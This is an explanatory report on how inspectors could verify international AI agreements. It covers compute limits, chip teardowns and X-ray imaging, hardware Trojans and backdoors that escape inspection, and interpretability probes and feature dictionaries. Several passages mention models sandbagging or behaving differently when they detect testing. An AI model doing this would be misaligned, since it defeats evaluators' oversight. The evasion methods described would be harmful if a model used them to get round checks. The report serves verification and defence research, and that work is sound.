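# International AI verification when few states or firms can inspect chips and models

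## What would inspectors of an AI agreement have to examine?

Verification means using evidence to check whether a party is keeping to an agreed rule. States have long done this for nuclear weapons and missiles, and since about 2023 a small research field has studied how they could do it for artificial intelligence. The inspected party, which technical papers call the "prover", is the state or firm whose chips, data centres or models are examined. The verifier is the state or body that must be convinced of compliance. A state can be both at once. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that some agreements require each state to demonstrate its own compliance while it checks its peers.

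As in arms control, inspections matter because a state that limits its own AI development while a rival carries on may fall behind and gain little safety. It may therefore refuse a deal that both sides would prefer if each could check that the other was keeping it. Harack and colleagues compare this to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players would both gain from cooperating but each has a reason not to. They also note that new ways of checking missiles helped make possible the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987.

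A large AI model consists of its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds to an input. Training sets those numbers by running enormous amounts of data through thousands of specialised chips, usually for months. Most proposals start with the chips because they are physical, expensive and countable, while weights, data and code are easy to copy and take up almost no space. Chip supply is also concentrated in one manufacturer, TSMC, which makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*.

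Suppose two rival states agree on a two-part rule, and others join later. Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and nobody may release a large model before it has passed agreed safety tests. The number is only illustrative, but *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes limits of this type on the scale of training, checked by tracking AI chips, under a coalition led by the United States and China. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) covers how to verify both the training limit and the authenticity of model tests. The amount of computation is an imperfect measure of danger, and it becomes less accurate over time because better algorithms get more capability from the same number of operations. Inspectors, however, would judge only whether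 a party has kept the rule, not whether the rule is a good one.

No international AI treaty with inspections appears to be in force as of early December 2026. In September the United States and China announced a dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, and a channel for reporting serious incidents. It was not clear what kind of incident would justify using the channel, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the dialogue to include an exchange of practices for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the November summit in Shenzhen, Bessent said that the two presidents had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions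 that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) mentions no inspections in connection with this agreement, and neither government has explained how it will work, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. There is still some demand for verification tools. On 28 July 2026 leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on ways of pacing AI development, according to the newsletter amodo in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*.

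### Four checks and six layers

The clearest breakdown of the inspector's task comes from Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They limit themselves to activities that occupy thousands of high-end chips for several months, and they assume that the inspected party first declares what computing equipment it owns and what it has used it for. Four things then need checking. Applied to the example rule, they are:

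1. **Declared uses are as claimed.** A developer declares a training run of 8 × 10²⁴ operations and presents the resulting model. The verifier has to establish that the chips really did that work and that this model came out of it, not a bigger one.
2. **Declared models have the required properties.** A declaration can be perfectly honest and still reveal a violation. A firm might openly declare a release and hope that nobody notices the missing safety test.
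3. **Known data centres are fully accounted for.** The declared run may have used only half of the chips, while the other half worked on something that nobody declared.
4. **No data centre is hidden.** This includes large numbers of chips scattered over many small sites.

If all four hold, no large violation can have happened, because everything declared complies and nothing large is undeclared. If any one fails, a large violation is possible even though the other three hold. Suppose a violator would face a 90% chance of detection for a false declaration, 80% for a model that fails its tests, 90% for secret work in a known data centre and 30% for work in a hidden one. A rational violator would build the hidden data centre, and the regime would catch violations about 30% of the time, however good its other checks were. Even a superb laboratory for examining chips adds nothing to the regime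 if the weak point is somewhere else. Baker and colleagues add that the route that is easiest to hide may be too costly to take, and that a violator could combine small breaches of several kinds. To deal with such combinations, they suggest stricter thresholds for each check, for instance half the size of the violation that matters.

Baker and colleagues then identify six "layers" of verification, each a set of methods that could in principle cover all four checks:

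- security features built into the AI chips, for example to log what the chips run;
- network taps, which intercept the data that chips exchange;
- analog sensors such as power meters, combined with re-running part of the declared work on separate, secured machines;
- whistleblower programmes;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence.

The last three layers need little new technology, but how well they work depends on how many people are involved in a violation, how loyal they are, and how well they lie. On-chip features could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but they raise severe security problems, including suppliers that one side does not trust. Baker and colleagues expect violators to be able to get around all three technical layers until research makes substantial progress.

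They describe the layers as largely independent. The human layers do seem independent of the technical ones, but the technical layers are probably less independent of one another than their number suggests. A tap, a sensor and the machine that repeats a calculation all contain electronics that someone has to trust to do only what they should. An undetected flaw in a widely used component could weaken several layers at once.

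### Shallow checks and deep inspection

Much of this work is shallow, meaning it involves counting, sealing, watching or asking. Scher and Thiergart describe inspectors who visit data centres, count the chips and set up security cameras to make sure none leave, all of which could start immediately if governments allowed the visits. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of their work adds that inspectors could examine patterns of power use and network traffic, which can help distinguish training a model from the everyday running of a finished one.

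Another fairly simple method is to restrict the connections between chips. Training across many machines requires them to exchange large amounts of data, whereas the text a finished model receives and produces amounts to little data. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links between them and a very slow link to the outside. Such a group can answer users' questions but cannot usefully join a large training run, and the inspector need not see any code.

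Shallow checks can show where a chip was and how heavily it was used more easily than what it was computing. The usual solution is to account for how chip-hours were spent. A data centre with 10,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the verifier can confirm what 6.9 million of them were for, the remaining 300,000 are enough for about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations. That is roughly a ninth of the limit in the example, so ten such months, or ten such data centres working together for one month, would exceed it. Scher and Thiergart therefore warn that inspectors may have to monitor quite small sites. They also regard power readings and similar measurements as a weak basis for the account when the inspected party is a well-resourced state.

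Deep inspection means examining the inside of a chip or model in a way that needs rare equipment, skill or access. The table shows where the example rule would require it.

| What the verifier checks | Shallow evidence | Where deep inspection comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Declared uses are as claimed | Interviews; power readings that fit the declared work | Chips whose records the verifier relies on, and machines that repeat the work |
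| Models have the required properties | Operations calculated from the declared design and data; documents showing that tests took place | The model itself, where tests of its answers could miss a dangerous ability |
| Known data centres are accounted for | Cameras, seals, power meters, restricted connections | Chips, if their own records supply the account |
| No data centre is hidden | Chip counts, supply-chain tracking, satellite images, whistleblowers | Seldom; perhaps a chip of unknown origin or performance |

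Inspectors would have to examine the chips themselves. Secure boot is a security feature that lets a chip run only approved system software, and a secret key inside the chip can sign the records this software produces. Anyone who extracts the key can sign false records. A hardware Trojan, a hidden malicious change made to a chip during design or manufacture, could make the records worthless even if nobody tampers with the chip later. Seals and cameras cannot rule out a Trojan, so someone has to take sample chips apart, image them (a teardown) and compare the results with a reference design, which is a trusted layout or known-good chip. The UN Scientific Advisory Board concludes that several states would have to audit hardware and software together to be confident that there were no secret backdoors.

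For models, the training limit is easier to verify than the safety tests. Once the verifier knows that the developer's declaration is true, it can calculate the number of operations from the model's design and the amount of training data. For the safety tests, the verifier must make sure that the developer has not substituted a weaker model for the one it intends to release, which requires a secure way to compare the two sets of weights. Even when the right model is tested, a good result may not show that it is safe. Harack and colleagues list "sandbagging", when a model performs below its real ability in a test, among the open problems of evaluation, and MIRI writes that as of 2026 AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them. Interpretability, the attempt to work out what a model computes from its weights and internal activity, might make up for the limits of testing,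 but the UN Scientific Advisory Board judged it inadequate for reliably verifying a model's inner workings to other parties.

In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that the vast majority of the verification methods they reviewed needed years of research. Harack and colleagues rate rules on data-centre computation as unverifiable if implemented today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, late November 2026) still describes mechanisms of varying maturity that need further research and testing. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that estimates for checks built into hardware range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility.

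### Why so few can look inside

Concentrated capability means that only a few states or firms can carry out a given deep inspection. It has three causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing about the others.

One obstacle to inspection is that few states or firms have the specialised tools and trained people needed to image an advanced chip or interpret the internal activity of a large model. A state without them can in principle buy the tools and train the people, given enough money and time.

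However skilled inspectors are, they also need the owner's permission to examine a model. Its weights and the algorithms behind it are among a developer's most valuable secrets, and a state may treat them as a matter of national security. Confidential Computing, a hardware feature that lets two parties run jointly reviewed code on private material and see only the result, is a partial solution. Baker and colleagues mention a pilot in which the UK AI Security Institute used it for safety tests with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. However, they expect that attackers could break current versions, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board doubts that the protection would hold against every state.

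Finally, inspectors would need reference data, which the maker holds. Even a perfect image of a chip does not show which circuits ought to be there, so an inspector needs the design to recognise an extra one. Baker and colleagues list matching a scanned layout to its design description among the open research problems. If American-designed chips fill an American data centre, a Chinese verifier depends on a firm in the inspected state for the reference design. China is trying to build its own range of AI chips, as Bessent remarked in November, and to the extent that it succeeds, American inspectors would depend on Chinese firms in the same way.

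### Who has to believe the finding?

How much this matters depends on who must accept the result. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear arms control, the United States and the Soviet Union checked each other directly, while the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked nuclear inspectorate, inspects on behalf of a large membership. In a two-party AI agreement, each rival has to satisfy its own experts, so it would not matter much if only those two states could take a chip apart, provided that each had the access and reference data it needed.

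Most states in an AI agreement would be asked to act on findings they could not reproduce. If one rival accuses the other of a forbidden training run and wants its allies to join in sanctions, the allies have to believe the accusation too, perhaps without a laboratory of their own. Secret intelligence is a poor basis for that because third parties find it hard to check. If the rule is to bind every state with large data centres, the finding also has to convince governments that trust neither rival. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* proposes Australia as a provider of verification, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board observes that a third party trusted by all is hard to identify.

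## How is an advanced AI chip examined, and who can do it?

Chip makers already use teardowns to find out why a part failed, and companies commission them in patent disputes. Inspectors verifying an AI agreement would have a harder job because they would be looking for a change that someone had tried to hide. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors strip a random sample of chips layer by layer and check the circuits, either as an alternative to monitoring the factory that makes them or in addition to it. They consider both methods to be among the technically ambitious options.

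### From the package to the circuit

The transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing, lie at the bottom of a chip, and a stack of metal wiring above connects them. A large chip has billions of transistors and, according to an industry figure that Baker and colleagues quote, up to 100 layers. In *SoK*, Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026) reviewed 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering and divided the work on a chip into five stages: preparing the sample, imaging it, joining the images, recognising the parts and reconstructing the circuit.

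The laboratory first removes the package, the chip's protective casing. Acid dissolves most plastic packages. Some advanced packages hold several pieces of silicon, called dies, under one metal lid, which the laboratory has to mill off. The team often sacrifices one sample, cutting straight through it to see each layer's thickness and composition. It then strips the layers from other samples with etching liquids, reactive gases, polishing or a beam of ions. The surface has to stay flat throughout, and the removal has to stop at exactly the right depth, because going too deep permanently damages the next layer.

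A scanning electron microscope then images each exposed layer. Each image covers only a small area, so software joins many overlapping images into a mosaic and aligns the mosaics of successive layers. Other software marks the transistors, the wires and the vias, which are the vertical connections between layers. Finally, it traces these connections to produce a netlist, which lists the chip's logic gates and the wires between them.

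Early mistakes carry through to the end. A speck of dust can hide part of a wire, so the software records a gap and the netlist describes a circuit that does not exist. Recognition software tuned on one chip often works badly on another, and Karadağ and colleagues expect people will still have to correct its output by hand. They also note that perfect results require several samples of the same chip.

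An inspector who has the maker's layout file, the exact drawing of every layer, can skip some of this and check the images against the drawing. The inspector still has to confirm that the drawing corresponds to the circuit the maker says it designed. Baker and colleagues mention that an inspector could re-run the software that turned the circuit into a layout, but this can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores for a single modern design, and the software may not produce the same layout twice.

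Thummala, Winton and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* that a deep forensic examination takes days to weeks per device. They wrote mainly about microcontrollers, which are far simpler than AI chips.

Published research also lags well behind the newest chips. The industry labels its manufacturing generations in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers meaning smaller parts. Of the chip papers Karadağ and colleagues reviewed, 39 do not specify which generation they studied. Most of the 40 others in their comparison cover generations from 180 nm to 28 nm, which manufacturers introduced between 1999 and 2010. Only four cover the transistor type that followed in about 2012, and none covers the type that reached production around 2022. The reviewers conclude that nobody can properly verify current generations.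 This may be too pessimistic about closed laboratories, since chip makers have to diagnose faults in their own newest products and commercial firms take chips apart soon after they go on sale. But a laboratory that can identify a chip's manufacturer has not necessarily checked every gate, and a verifier who relies on published methods has little guidance for current chips.

### X-rays instead of acid

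X-rays pass through a chip, so in principle a laboratory could use them to examine one without taking it apart, but no available X-ray lens can focus sharply enough to show the smallest structures. Researchers at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland use a method called ptychography, which doesn't need a lens. They move the sample through the beam in tiny overlapping steps and record how the X-rays scatter at each one. A computer reconstructs an image from the overlaps, and views from many angles give a three-dimensional picture. The beam comes from the Swiss Light Source, a synchrotron (a particle accelerator that produces very intense X-rays).

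The team reached a resolution of 15 nanometres in 2017 but made little further progress until it discovered that the beam was wobbling slightly. It then took many short exposures, sorted them by the beam's actual position, and reached 4 nanometres in 2024, according to EPFL's *X-ray world record*. That is fine enough to show the transistors and wires of an advanced commercial chip. However, the sample was less than five thousandths of a millimetre across, and the researchers had to cut it out of the chip with an ion beam. Collecting the data took 40 hours, which a synchrotron upgrade could in theory reduce to one hour, according to Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024).

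A related method leaves the chip in one piece by tilting it in the beam. In *Chip Scan*, Holler, Odstrcil and colleagues used it to image the lowest wiring layer of a 16 nm chip and confirmed that the connections matched the design file. They then put a fake wiring pattern into the file, and their software found the mismatch. An inspector would want to make the same comparison, but this one covered a very small area. Scanning a circle 40 micrometres wide took 60 hours at a resolution of 19 nanometres, and at that rate a square millimetre would take more than five years. The researchers calculated that better X-ray sources and optics could eventually cover a square millimetre in under 30 hours, though only at 50 nanometres, which is too coarse for the finest wires. According to USC Viterbi's *Groundbreaking Method Detects Defective Computer Chips* (2019), one of the researchers, Anthony Levi,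 imagined the technique becoming part of a certification process for chips used by businesses and governments.

Germany also has such a facility. *BeST* (2026) describes ptychography at the PETRA III synchrotron in Hamburg on a commercial 40 nm microcontroller that researchers had thinned from the back. Machines that fit into an ordinary laboratory are much less precise. Commercial ones typically resolve 300 nanometres to 1 micrometre, according to *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026), which also predicts that synchrotrons will always be faster and sharper than laboratory machines. For now, X-rays could help inspectors look closely at a suspicious spot, but they cannot replace the microscope for searching a whole chip.

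### A search for forty changes

Besides letting a chip sign false records, a hardware Trojan could disable the chip on command or leak a secret key. Ordinary testing may never reveal it, because an attacker can design it to activate only on a rare combination of signals.

The best-documented search for such changes is *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), in which Puschner, Moos and colleagues examined four chips from different manufacturing generations. Moos had designed the chips during doctoral research, so the team had both the layouts and the finished products. They could not alter the finished chips, so Moos acted as the attacker by altering the layouts instead. Either way, the searchers had to find the few places where chip and layout differed, without knowing what had changed or where.

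The changes affected standard cells, the small ready-made blocks, such as logic gates, that designers assemble into a chip. In each chip, four changes each represented an extra cell where the layout showed only filler, and six each represented one working cell replaced by another. The searchers milled and etched away the silicon from the back until they reached the cells, then imaged them with an electron microscope. Their software looked for extra cells by checking for vias where there should have been none, and for replacements by comparing each cell with a known example of the same type.

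| Chip generation | Cells examined | Area imaged | Imaging time | Changes found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 2.09 mm² | about 34 hours | 10 of 10 | 136 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 1.85 mm² | about 23 hours | 10 of 10 | 6 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 1.05 mm² | about 53 hours | 10 of 10 | 15 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 0.96 mm² | about 36 hours | 7 of 10 | 360 |

The searchers found 37 of the 40 changes among 3.4 million cells and raised 517 false alarms. All three misses were replaced cells on the 28 nm chip. Dust and debris affected 161 cells, and on the smallest chip a single speck or hair could cover a whole row, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. The researchers expected better results with a clean room and a microscope built for imaging chips.

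This was a good result for chips of that size, but the method does not scale easily. The largest AI processors can have a die of about 800 square millimetres. At the pace of the 28 nm test, one microscope would need about 30,000 hours, or nearly three and a half years, to image the cells of one such processor, and the software would raise about 300,000 false alarms. Newer chips also need finer images because they have far more transistors per square millimetre. The test covered only the bottom of the chip, so it would not have revealed a rerouted wire higher up.

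Inspectors could reduce the work by examining only the parts the agreement relies on. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting the scan to a known component such as the hardware security module, which protects the chip's keys. A Trojan elsewhere on the chip could still matter if it can reach or bypass the module, so inspectors would first need to understand how the module connects to the rest of the chip.

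### Changes that do not show

The changes in the 2023 test were at random positions, and a competent attacker would choose more carefully. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, reused the same images to find which cells an attacker could swap undetected. They first built a better comparison method, which averages many examples of each cell to remove noise. It found every change in the original test, including the three the first team had missed, and gave fewer false alarms on three of the four chips.

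However, the same analysis revealed pairs of cells that look the same, or almost the same, from the back but do different things. Most are logical opposites, such as a buffer, which passes on the signal it receives, and an inverter, which reverses it. Such pairs exist in all four generations and are most common in the smallest. Dorschel and colleagues used them to design a backdoor that gives a program privileges it should not have on a small open-source processor. The backdoor works, and an inspector using images of this kind would not see it.

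Better images might distinguish some of these pairs, since the finding applies only to backside images of this quality. Designers can also avoid using lookalike cells, which Dorschel and colleagues expect to have little effect on chip area or speed. But this has to be done before manufacture, so it can't help verify the millions of AI chips already in data centres, and it requires the cooperation of whoever designs the next ones.

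Other changes leave the layout intact. Manufacturers add small amounts of other elements, called dopants, to silicon to set how each transistor behaves. By altering the doping, a factory can make a transistor stay on permanently without changing the shape of any wire, via or cell. Standard images show only shapes, so the altered chip still matches its drawing. Some microscopy techniques make dopants visible, but Dorschel and colleagues expect that imaging them uniformly across a whole die would be expensive and difficult. Holler and colleagues note that their X-ray microscope can also detect dopants, though they did not demonstrate a search for doping changes.

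Dorschel and colleagues leave doping attacks out of their study because they see no practical defence against a factory that can do anything it likes. That limit is reasonable for a company worried about one dishonest employee at its supplier, but harder to accept for a state worried about a rival state that may control the factory.

### When the reference design is false

All of these comparisons need a reference design that the inspector can trust. Puschner and colleagues assumed that the original layout was free of backdoors, and the 2026 follow-up made the same assumption. This assumption suits a company that designs its own chips and sends them to someone else's factory. But in an AI agreement, the inspected party or a firm under its influence may have designed the chip.

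Suppose a chip's designer adds a circuit that lets anyone with a secret code sign false records. The circuit is in the layout file, so the factory builds it. An inspector who strips the chip and images every layer perfectly will find that it matches the layout file, because the file includes the circuit. For the same reason, comparing H20 chips with Nvidia's own drawings would not settle the suspicion of a backdoor that Chinese authorities raised in 2025.

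If the designer is untrusted, the inspector would also have to work out what the design does and whether any part of it is harmful, which Baker and colleagues list as a separate requirement. This is much harder than matching images, because a netlist is a mass of gates without labels or explanations, and a deliberate weakness may look like an ordinary design error. An untrusted designer could also understate a chip's speed. If inspectors count operations by multiplying chip-hours by declared speed, a chip that runs twice as fast as declared lets its owner do twice the permitted work. This is easier to expose, since inspectors can run the chip beside known ones or work out from a scan how many operations it can perform at once.

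Testing a chip from the outside avoids some of these problems. Thummala and colleagues trained software on the power consumption of untampered microcontrollers so that it would flag any that behaved differently. They intend this as a quick screen before a full examination, but it still needs devices known to be good. Hasan, Paria and colleagues (2026) note in *COVERT* that most methods for finding Trojans need a trusted chip, access to the design or changes to the design, and a buyer of commercial chips has none of these. They instead use a language model to write programs that push a processor into rare internal states, where an attacker would probably hide a trigger. The programs reached more than 80% of the rarest states on two open-source processors. Both processors are very different from an AI chip, and a tester who sets off a Trojan must still notice that something has gone wrong.

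*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys the possible attacks from design through manufacture and the defences against them. It concludes that no single technique provides enough protection, and recommends several layers of defence, with the strictest checks for the chips whose compromise would do the most damage, and neutral authorities to help carry them out. The experiments above also suggest that no single technique is enough, since microscopes miss some changes, electrical tests miss others, and both usually depend on a trusted reference. Under an AI agreement, the strictest checks would presumably go to the machines that repeat a developer's calculations, because there are fewer of them and more depends on each one.

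### How many chips do inspectors have to destroy?

A teardown destroys the chip, so inspectors cannot use it on chips that will stay in service. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024), which deals with secure areas inside processors, therefore recommends combining destructive inspection with "cut-and-choose". The supplier presents a batch, the inspector picks chips at random to destroy, and the results serve as evidence about the rest. The supplier must not be able to predict or influence the choice.

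The size of the sample follows from simple probability. Let p be the fraction of chips that someone has altered, and d the probability that the laboratory recognises an altered chip when it examines one. Each examined chip then has a probability pd of exposing the alteration and 1 − pd of exposing nothing. If the results are independent, the probability that k chips all expose nothing is (1 − pd)^k, so the probability of at least one discovery is

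1 − (1 − pd)^k.

For a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip, k has to be roughly 3 divided by pd. If 1% of the chips are altered, the laboratory has to examine about 300 chips if it never misses an altered one, or about 600 if it misses half of them. The table converts these numbers into microscope time, assuming 40 hours per chip. That is about how long the 28 nm test took to image and analyse one square millimetre, excluding sample preparation.

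| Altered chips (p) | Recognition (d) | Chips needed for 95% | Time on one microscope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 29 | 48 days |
| 10% | 50% | 59 | 98 days |
| 1% | 100% | 299 | 1.4 years |
| 1% | 50% | 598 | 2.7 years |
| 0.1% | 100% | 2,995 | 14 years |

If each chip took a full week, 299 chips would take one team nearly six years and ten teams about seven months. The limit is budget, since money can buy more teams and microscopes. A state with only one laboratory could not finish soon enough for the results to be useful.

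The value of p should depend on how many altered chips a violator needs. In a data centre with 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, 1% is 100 chips, which would take more than three years to exceed the training limit of 10²⁵ operations. Inspectors there could reasonably set p at 10%, and a sample of 29 chips might be enough. If a state has 100,000 such chips, however, 1% of them could exceed the limit in about four months. Sampling works worst when a violator needs only one altered chip, for example because it can leak a key that all the others share. To have a 95% chance of picking that chip, inspectors would have to destroy 95% of the batch.

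The formula also assumes that each examination has an independent chance of success. That is reasonable if the laboratory misses half the alterations because of dust or blurred images. But the 50% may instead express doubt about whether the method can detect this kind of alteration at all. In that case, the chance of discovery never rises above 50%, however many chips the inspectors destroy, because a method that cannot detect the alteration will miss it in every chip.

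A false reference design is the extreme case. Every chip carries the same alteration, so p is 100% and examining one chip would be enough if the reference were accurate. But because the reference is false, d is zero, and examiners have no chance of discovering the alteration however many chips they sample.

Baker and colleagues suggest speeding up the work by examining many chips at once, scanning each layer with several electron beams, or stripping each copy of a chip to a different layer so that microscopes can image all the layers simultaneously. Stripping copies to different layers works well if all the chips are identical. If only some are altered, the laboratory will usually miss the alteration because it sees just one layer of each chip. With 20 layers and an alteration visible in only one, the chance of detecting it in an altered chip (d) falls to 5%, and a search for 1% of altered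 chips needs about 6,000 samples instead of 300.

### Who has the laboratories?

Equipment for preparing and imaging samples costs millions of dollars, and few people know how to use it well. Karadağ and colleagues name government agencies, defence contractors and specialised companies as the main users. Chip makers have much of the same equipment, which they use to analyse failures. The German Federal Criminal Police Office took part in the 2023 search for altered cells.

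A state that wants to build its own laboratory cannot simply copy published work. Karadağ and colleagues tested all 30 sets of tools, images and other materials released with the papers they reviewed, and could reproduce the main results with only seven. Chipmakers' rights over their designs often prevent researchers from publishing chip images, and the field lacks the kind of large hobbyist community that improves software tools. A newcomer would have to hire experienced people or spend years learning by trial and error.

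Little is public about how well China can examine advanced chips. The review by Karadağ and colleagues excludes papers that are not in English, so it could easily miss Chinese work. China very probably has the basic equipment and skills, because it operates synchrotrons and makes its own chips, and a chip industry needs failure analysis. No published test shows whether Chinese laboratories could search a leading American AI chip for a well-hidden Trojan, or whether American laboratories could do the same with a Chinese chip.

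### TechInsights and Huawei

The best-known recent teardowns of AI chips come from TechInsights, a company based in Ottawa. Since 2023 it has played a key role in revealing how the Chinese technology company Huawei makes its chips, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Blacklists Researcher That Exposed Huawei Chip Secrets* (2025). In 2024 it helped show that TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, had made Huawei's Ascend 910B AI chip despite American sanctions. The discovery exposed TSMC to a possible $1 billion fine, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bans research company that helped unearth Huawei's use of TSMC tech*.

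In early October 2025 TechInsights published a teardown of the newer Ascend 910C. TechInsights reported that some Ascend processors contained advanced components from TSMC and from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix, according to World Trade Scanner's *Beijing Blacklists Canadian Chip Consultancy Behind Huawei Teardowns as Tech War Escalates*. The finding was awkward for Huawei, which had spent years trying to replace foreign technology.

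The purpose of these teardowns was to find out where a chip's parts came from, which is easier than showing that a chip has no Trojan. Factories build transistors and wiring in recognisably different ways, so a laboratory can often identify the manufacturer without the design file and without checking every cell. Inspectors could use the same skill to trace chips of unknown origin, but they would learn little about whether a chip's records have been falsified.

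On 9 October 2025, a few days after the report, China's Ministry of Commerce put TechInsights on its Unreliable Entity List. The order barred organisations and individuals in China from doing business with the company or giving it data or sensitive information. The ministry cited national security, according to Gülen (2025), in *What did TechInsights find in Huawei’s chips to get banned by China?*. It also accused TechInsights and other listed entities of defying China's objections through activities that included military-technical cooperation with Taiwan.

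The timing suggests that the Huawei reports contributed to the listing, which MLex's *China blacklists Canada's TechInsights after Huawei chip teardown reports* (2025) describes as a signal that Beijing would protect its chip makers. But the ministry listed several defence and drone companies in the same order, and China tightened its rare earth export controls at the same time, so the reports were probably not the only reason.

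The listing also covers nine subsidiaries of TechInsights. In spring 2026, neither of two database entries on the order, Global Trade Alert's *China* and Digital Policy Alert's *China*, showed that China had withdrawn it. The order makes it harder for TechInsights to obtain chips and information from inside China, but a laboratory abroad can still take apart any Huawei chip it manages to buy elsewhere. Treaty inspectors would have fewer options, because they would have to take a random sample from the data centres, and only the inspected state can let them in.

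## How is a large model examined from the inside, and who can do it?

Inspectors of closed models depend on the inspected party even more than chip inspectors do, because the developer keeps the weights private and customers can use the model only over the internet. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. How much an inspector can learn about a closed model depends on what access the developer gives them and how well the available methods work.

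### Four levels of access

At the lowest level of access, an inspector can only ask the model questions and read its answers, as any customer can. Evaluators usually get a little more. When METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI supplied a "railfree" version as well as the final one and let the evaluators read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before its answer (METR, 2026). An inspector can prove that a model has an ability, such as writing working attack software, by getting it to do so in a test. It's much harder to prove that a model lacks an ability, because the inspector may have asked in the wrong way or the model may be deliberately underperforming.

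An inspector with access to a model's internal activity may find signs of something that does not appear in its answers. A model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through dozens of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of several thousand numbers that depend on the text. The developer can run the model and give the inspector recordings of these numbers without handing over the weights, but the inspector then has to trust that the recordings are genuine and come from the right model.

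An inspector who has the weights can run the model on separate machines, repeat any test and record any activity. The inspector can also train the model a little further, which sometimes brings out an ability the model did not show before.

Even the weights don't tell an inspector everything about how a developer trained the model. A common approximation is that training takes six operations for each weight and each token of training text:

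operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens.

Training a model with 100 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the example limit of 10²⁵. Training it on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which breaks the rule. The file of weights is the same size in both cases, so an inspector cannot tell from its size how many tokens the model was trained on.

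For that, inspectors need the training data and records, including logs, internal test results and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, gives further reasons to seek this access. A company may use a dangerous model internally long before releasing it, and the risk also depends on how well the company monitors that use. Tests of the final version alone would miss both problems. They may also mislead if the model can recognise that it is being tested and behaves differently.

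Inspectors do not always get these levels of access in order. A developer might show an inspector its training records but refuse access to the weights. The records could be enough to check the training limit, but not to test for sandbagging.

### Probes, features and translations

Interpretability methods mostly work on internal activity. Call the list of numbers for one token at one layer *h*.

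A probe is a small classifier that looks for one property in *h*. To build a probe for deception, researchers collect many examples of honest and deceptive text, run them through the model and record *h* for each. They then choose a list of numbers *w*, as long as *h*, and a constant *b*, so that

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

is close to 1 for the deceptive examples and close to 0 for the honest ones. Here w·h means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The researchers test the probe on examples they held back and then run it on new text, where a high value of *p* is a warning.

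Probes take little enough compute to run on everything a model writes, but someone has to know in advance what to look for. A probe trained on staged lies may have learned to recognise the staging rather than the lying. Even a probe that works shows only that *h* contains some information, which the model may not be using.

False alarms are also a problem when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a probe catches 99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. If 100 answers in a million are deceptive, the probe will flag 99 of them along with about 10,000 honest answers, so only about one warning in a hundred is correct. That may be accurate enough to choose which answers to study more closely, but it's far too weak to support an accusation against a state.

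Inspectors who don't know what to look for can instead break the activity down into features, which are patterns that ideally correspond to one concept each. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder. It is a small neural network that learns a long dictionary of patterns d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on, and rebuilds each *h* from a few of them:

ĥ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

The number f₁ is the strength of the first feature, and so on, and *b* is a constant list. Training tries to make the following sum as small as possible:

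‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …).

The first term measures how far the rebuilt activity ĥ is from the original. The second is a penalty, weighted by λ, that keeps most strengths at zero. Researchers then label each feature by reading the texts in which it is strongest. To check the label, they turn the feature up or down and see how the model's answers change.

The dictionary never rebuilds the model's activity perfectly, and the part it misses may contain what the inspector is looking for. The feature labels are also guesses, and a larger dictionary may split one feature into several. A feature list without "bioweapons" is therefore weak evidence that the model contains no information about bioweapons.

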